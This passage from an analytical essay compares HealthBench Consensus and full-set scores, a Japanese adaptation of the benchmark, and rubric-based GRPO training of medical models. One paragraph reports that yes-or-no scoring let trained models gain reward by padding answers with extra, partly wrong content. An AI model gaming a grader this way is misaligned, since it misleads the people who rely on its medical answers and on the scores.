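Scores varied less on Consensus (83% to 93%) than on the full set (32% to 60%). Six of the 21 pairs of models also ranked in opposite orders on the two sets. For example, gpt-oss-20b beat GPT-4o by 10.5 points on the full set but lost to it by 6.1 on Consensus. The order also reversed at the top of another OpenAI chart, where the larger GPT-5 thinking model led its mini version on the full set (67.2% to 64.1%) but trailed it on Consensus (95.7% to 96.5%).

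These models are old now, and Consensus leaves even less room to distinguish between newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives length-adjusted scores for four ChatGPT models. They scored 94.6% to 95.5% on Consensus, 49.6% to 55.0% on the full set and 20.2% to 31.4% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 Instant by 8.5 points on Hard but only 0.8 on Consensus.

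The gap between the two sets arises partly because they contain different kinds of criteria, not only because Consensus leaves out those that physicians dispute. Consensus contains only general criteria, whereas most criteria in the full set require particular facts. OpenAI's length adjustment is further evidence of this difference. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 extra characters on the full set but only 0.20 on Consensus, presumably because longer answers include more of the facts that conversation-specific criteria reward. A fairer test of selecting criteria by agreement would be to have physicians review a sample of conversation-specific criteria, then compare scores with and without the ones they dispute.

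General criteria are still useful as a minimum standard, especially if developers report serious failures separately. o1 and o3 scored similarly on Consensus overall (91.5% and 92.8%), but on the part that covers urgent situations, OpenAI reports error rates of 18.5% for o1 and 3.4% for o3. General criteria can't replace specific ones, however. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics without fact-checking criteria often gave true and false answers the same score.

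### When faults average out

A faulty criterion can greatly change one answer's score while barely affecting how models rank. If the sertraline rubric has about 50 positive points, changing the criterion from +7 to −10 lowers the score of an answer that meets it by roughly 0.3. That lowers a model's average by about 0.004 over 79 conversations, and by less than 0.0001 over 5,000.

The Japanese benchmark shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models on a plain translation of the benchmark and on the final version. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.817, so about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. The top two and bottom three models kept their places. Some of the change occurred because the team had adapted 35 of the 79 conversations for Japan.

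To isolate the effect of the criteria, the researchers regraded the same answers in the 44 conversations that had not changed. On modified criteria, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone. The changes largely cancelled out, so the average score rose by only 0.018, with a 95% interval that included zero.

Deeper edits changed more verdicts. Verdicts changed 10.7% of the time when the drafting model had only rephrased the translation, 25.5% when the edit was specific to Japan, and 51.8% when the criterion's points had changed. The last figure is based on few criteria, and the grader's input included the points as well as the text, so the new points may have influenced its verdicts.

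Faults don't average out if they affect some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.07 to 0.08 higher on the final benchmark than on the translation, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.02 lower. This widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3-8B from 0.22 to 0.31. GPT-6.1-Sol also overtook Weblab-MedLLM, a Japanese medical model. Rankings are probably reliable for models whose scores are far apart, but less so for close ones, and they are a poor guide to whether any particular criterion is right.

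### Why training on a rubric is different

In a ranking, models write their answers without being shaped by the criteria. In training, the criteria shape the answers. Zhu and colleagues trained models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method in which the model writes several answers to one question and a grader scores each. The method then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

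$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar{R}$ is the average score in the group and $s_R$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the mother taking sertraline, identical except that two suggest skipping a dose. Under HealthBench's original +7 criterion, those two get an advantage of about 1.62 and the other six get −0.54. These values would be the same if the criterion were worth one point, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Each round of training therefore makes the advice more common. Once all eight answers include it, the criterion stops affecting the advantages, but the model has already learned to give the advice every time.

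In training, inconsistent grading does less damage than a wrong criterion that graders apply consistently, because random errors push the model in different directions and partly cancel over many updates. The sertraline criterion, which is nearly harmless in a ranking, is the most dangerous of the four cases in training. Developers who train on a rubric should therefore devote more of their physicians' time to endorsement than those who only rank models.

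A fault that recurs across rubrics can change how the model answers everything, while a fault in the rubric for one conversation may affect only similar questions. Yes-or-no scoring gives an incorrect claim the same zero as a missing one, so a model can gain by adding content even if some of it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues tried deducting a point for a wrong claim instead. Answers late in training averaged 4,738 tokens, compared with 5,223 under yes-or-no scoring, and the average score on six medical benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 51.5. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that yes-or-no scoring had encouraged padding.

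### Training on consensus criteria

The same study is the closest available test of whether selecting criteria by agreement improves training. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 5,166 questions. The criteria came either from one of three language models or from a process that kept only criteria all three had proposed. The questions, yes-or-no scoring and training schedule were the same for every copy.

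| Source of training criteria | HealthBench Hard | Six medical benchmarks, average | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.6 | 48.9 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 47.5 | 80.6 |
| All three models agreed | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |

Consensus criteria raised the HealthBench Hard score by 6.7 points over the best single source. Longer answers don't explain the gain, because the consensus run's answers were slightly shorter than those from the other runs at the same stage of training. But the medical average, which includes HealthBench Hard, was only 0.3 points higher, so most of the benefit was on a benchmark that also uses rubrics.

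Instruction following fell by about 42 points from the untrained model. The full method, which also deducted points for wrong claims and compared answers in pairs when all eight had the same score, raised it to 74.7. Most of that recovery came with the pairwise comparisons, although they affected only 0.6% of the groups of answers. Such a large effect from so few groups could partly reflect variation between training runs, which can't be measured here because each version was trained only once.

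The "consensus" was also among language models, not physicians. The three models could share an error, and requiring all three to agree may exclude a useful criterion that only one of them produced, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. A fourth model had also screened the criteria for mistakes, which may account for some of the gain. Even a sound criterion doesn't help if the grader misapplies it. In one example, the grader marked two answers as meeting all seven criteria, although one gave a radiation dose rate 3,600 times too high and a criterion stated the correct value.

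General criteria may be less of a disadvantage in training than in testing. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones. Models trained on the relevant ones did about as well on new conversations as models trained on the physicians' conversation-specific criteria, even though every general criterion carried equal weight. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with only the relevant criteria and 0.051 with all 29, so a sound criterion can do harm in a conversation where it isn't relevant.

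Yang and colleagues selected their criteria by grouping similar texts and refining the groups by hand, not by asking physicians which ones they endorsed. They also warn that training may teach models to neglect whatever the criteria don't measure. Testing the models with HealthBench's own rubrics can't rule that out. A more direct experiment would be to train one copy of a model on HealthBench's original criteria and another on versions that physicians had corrected. Physicians who had seen neither rubric could then compare the two models' answers.
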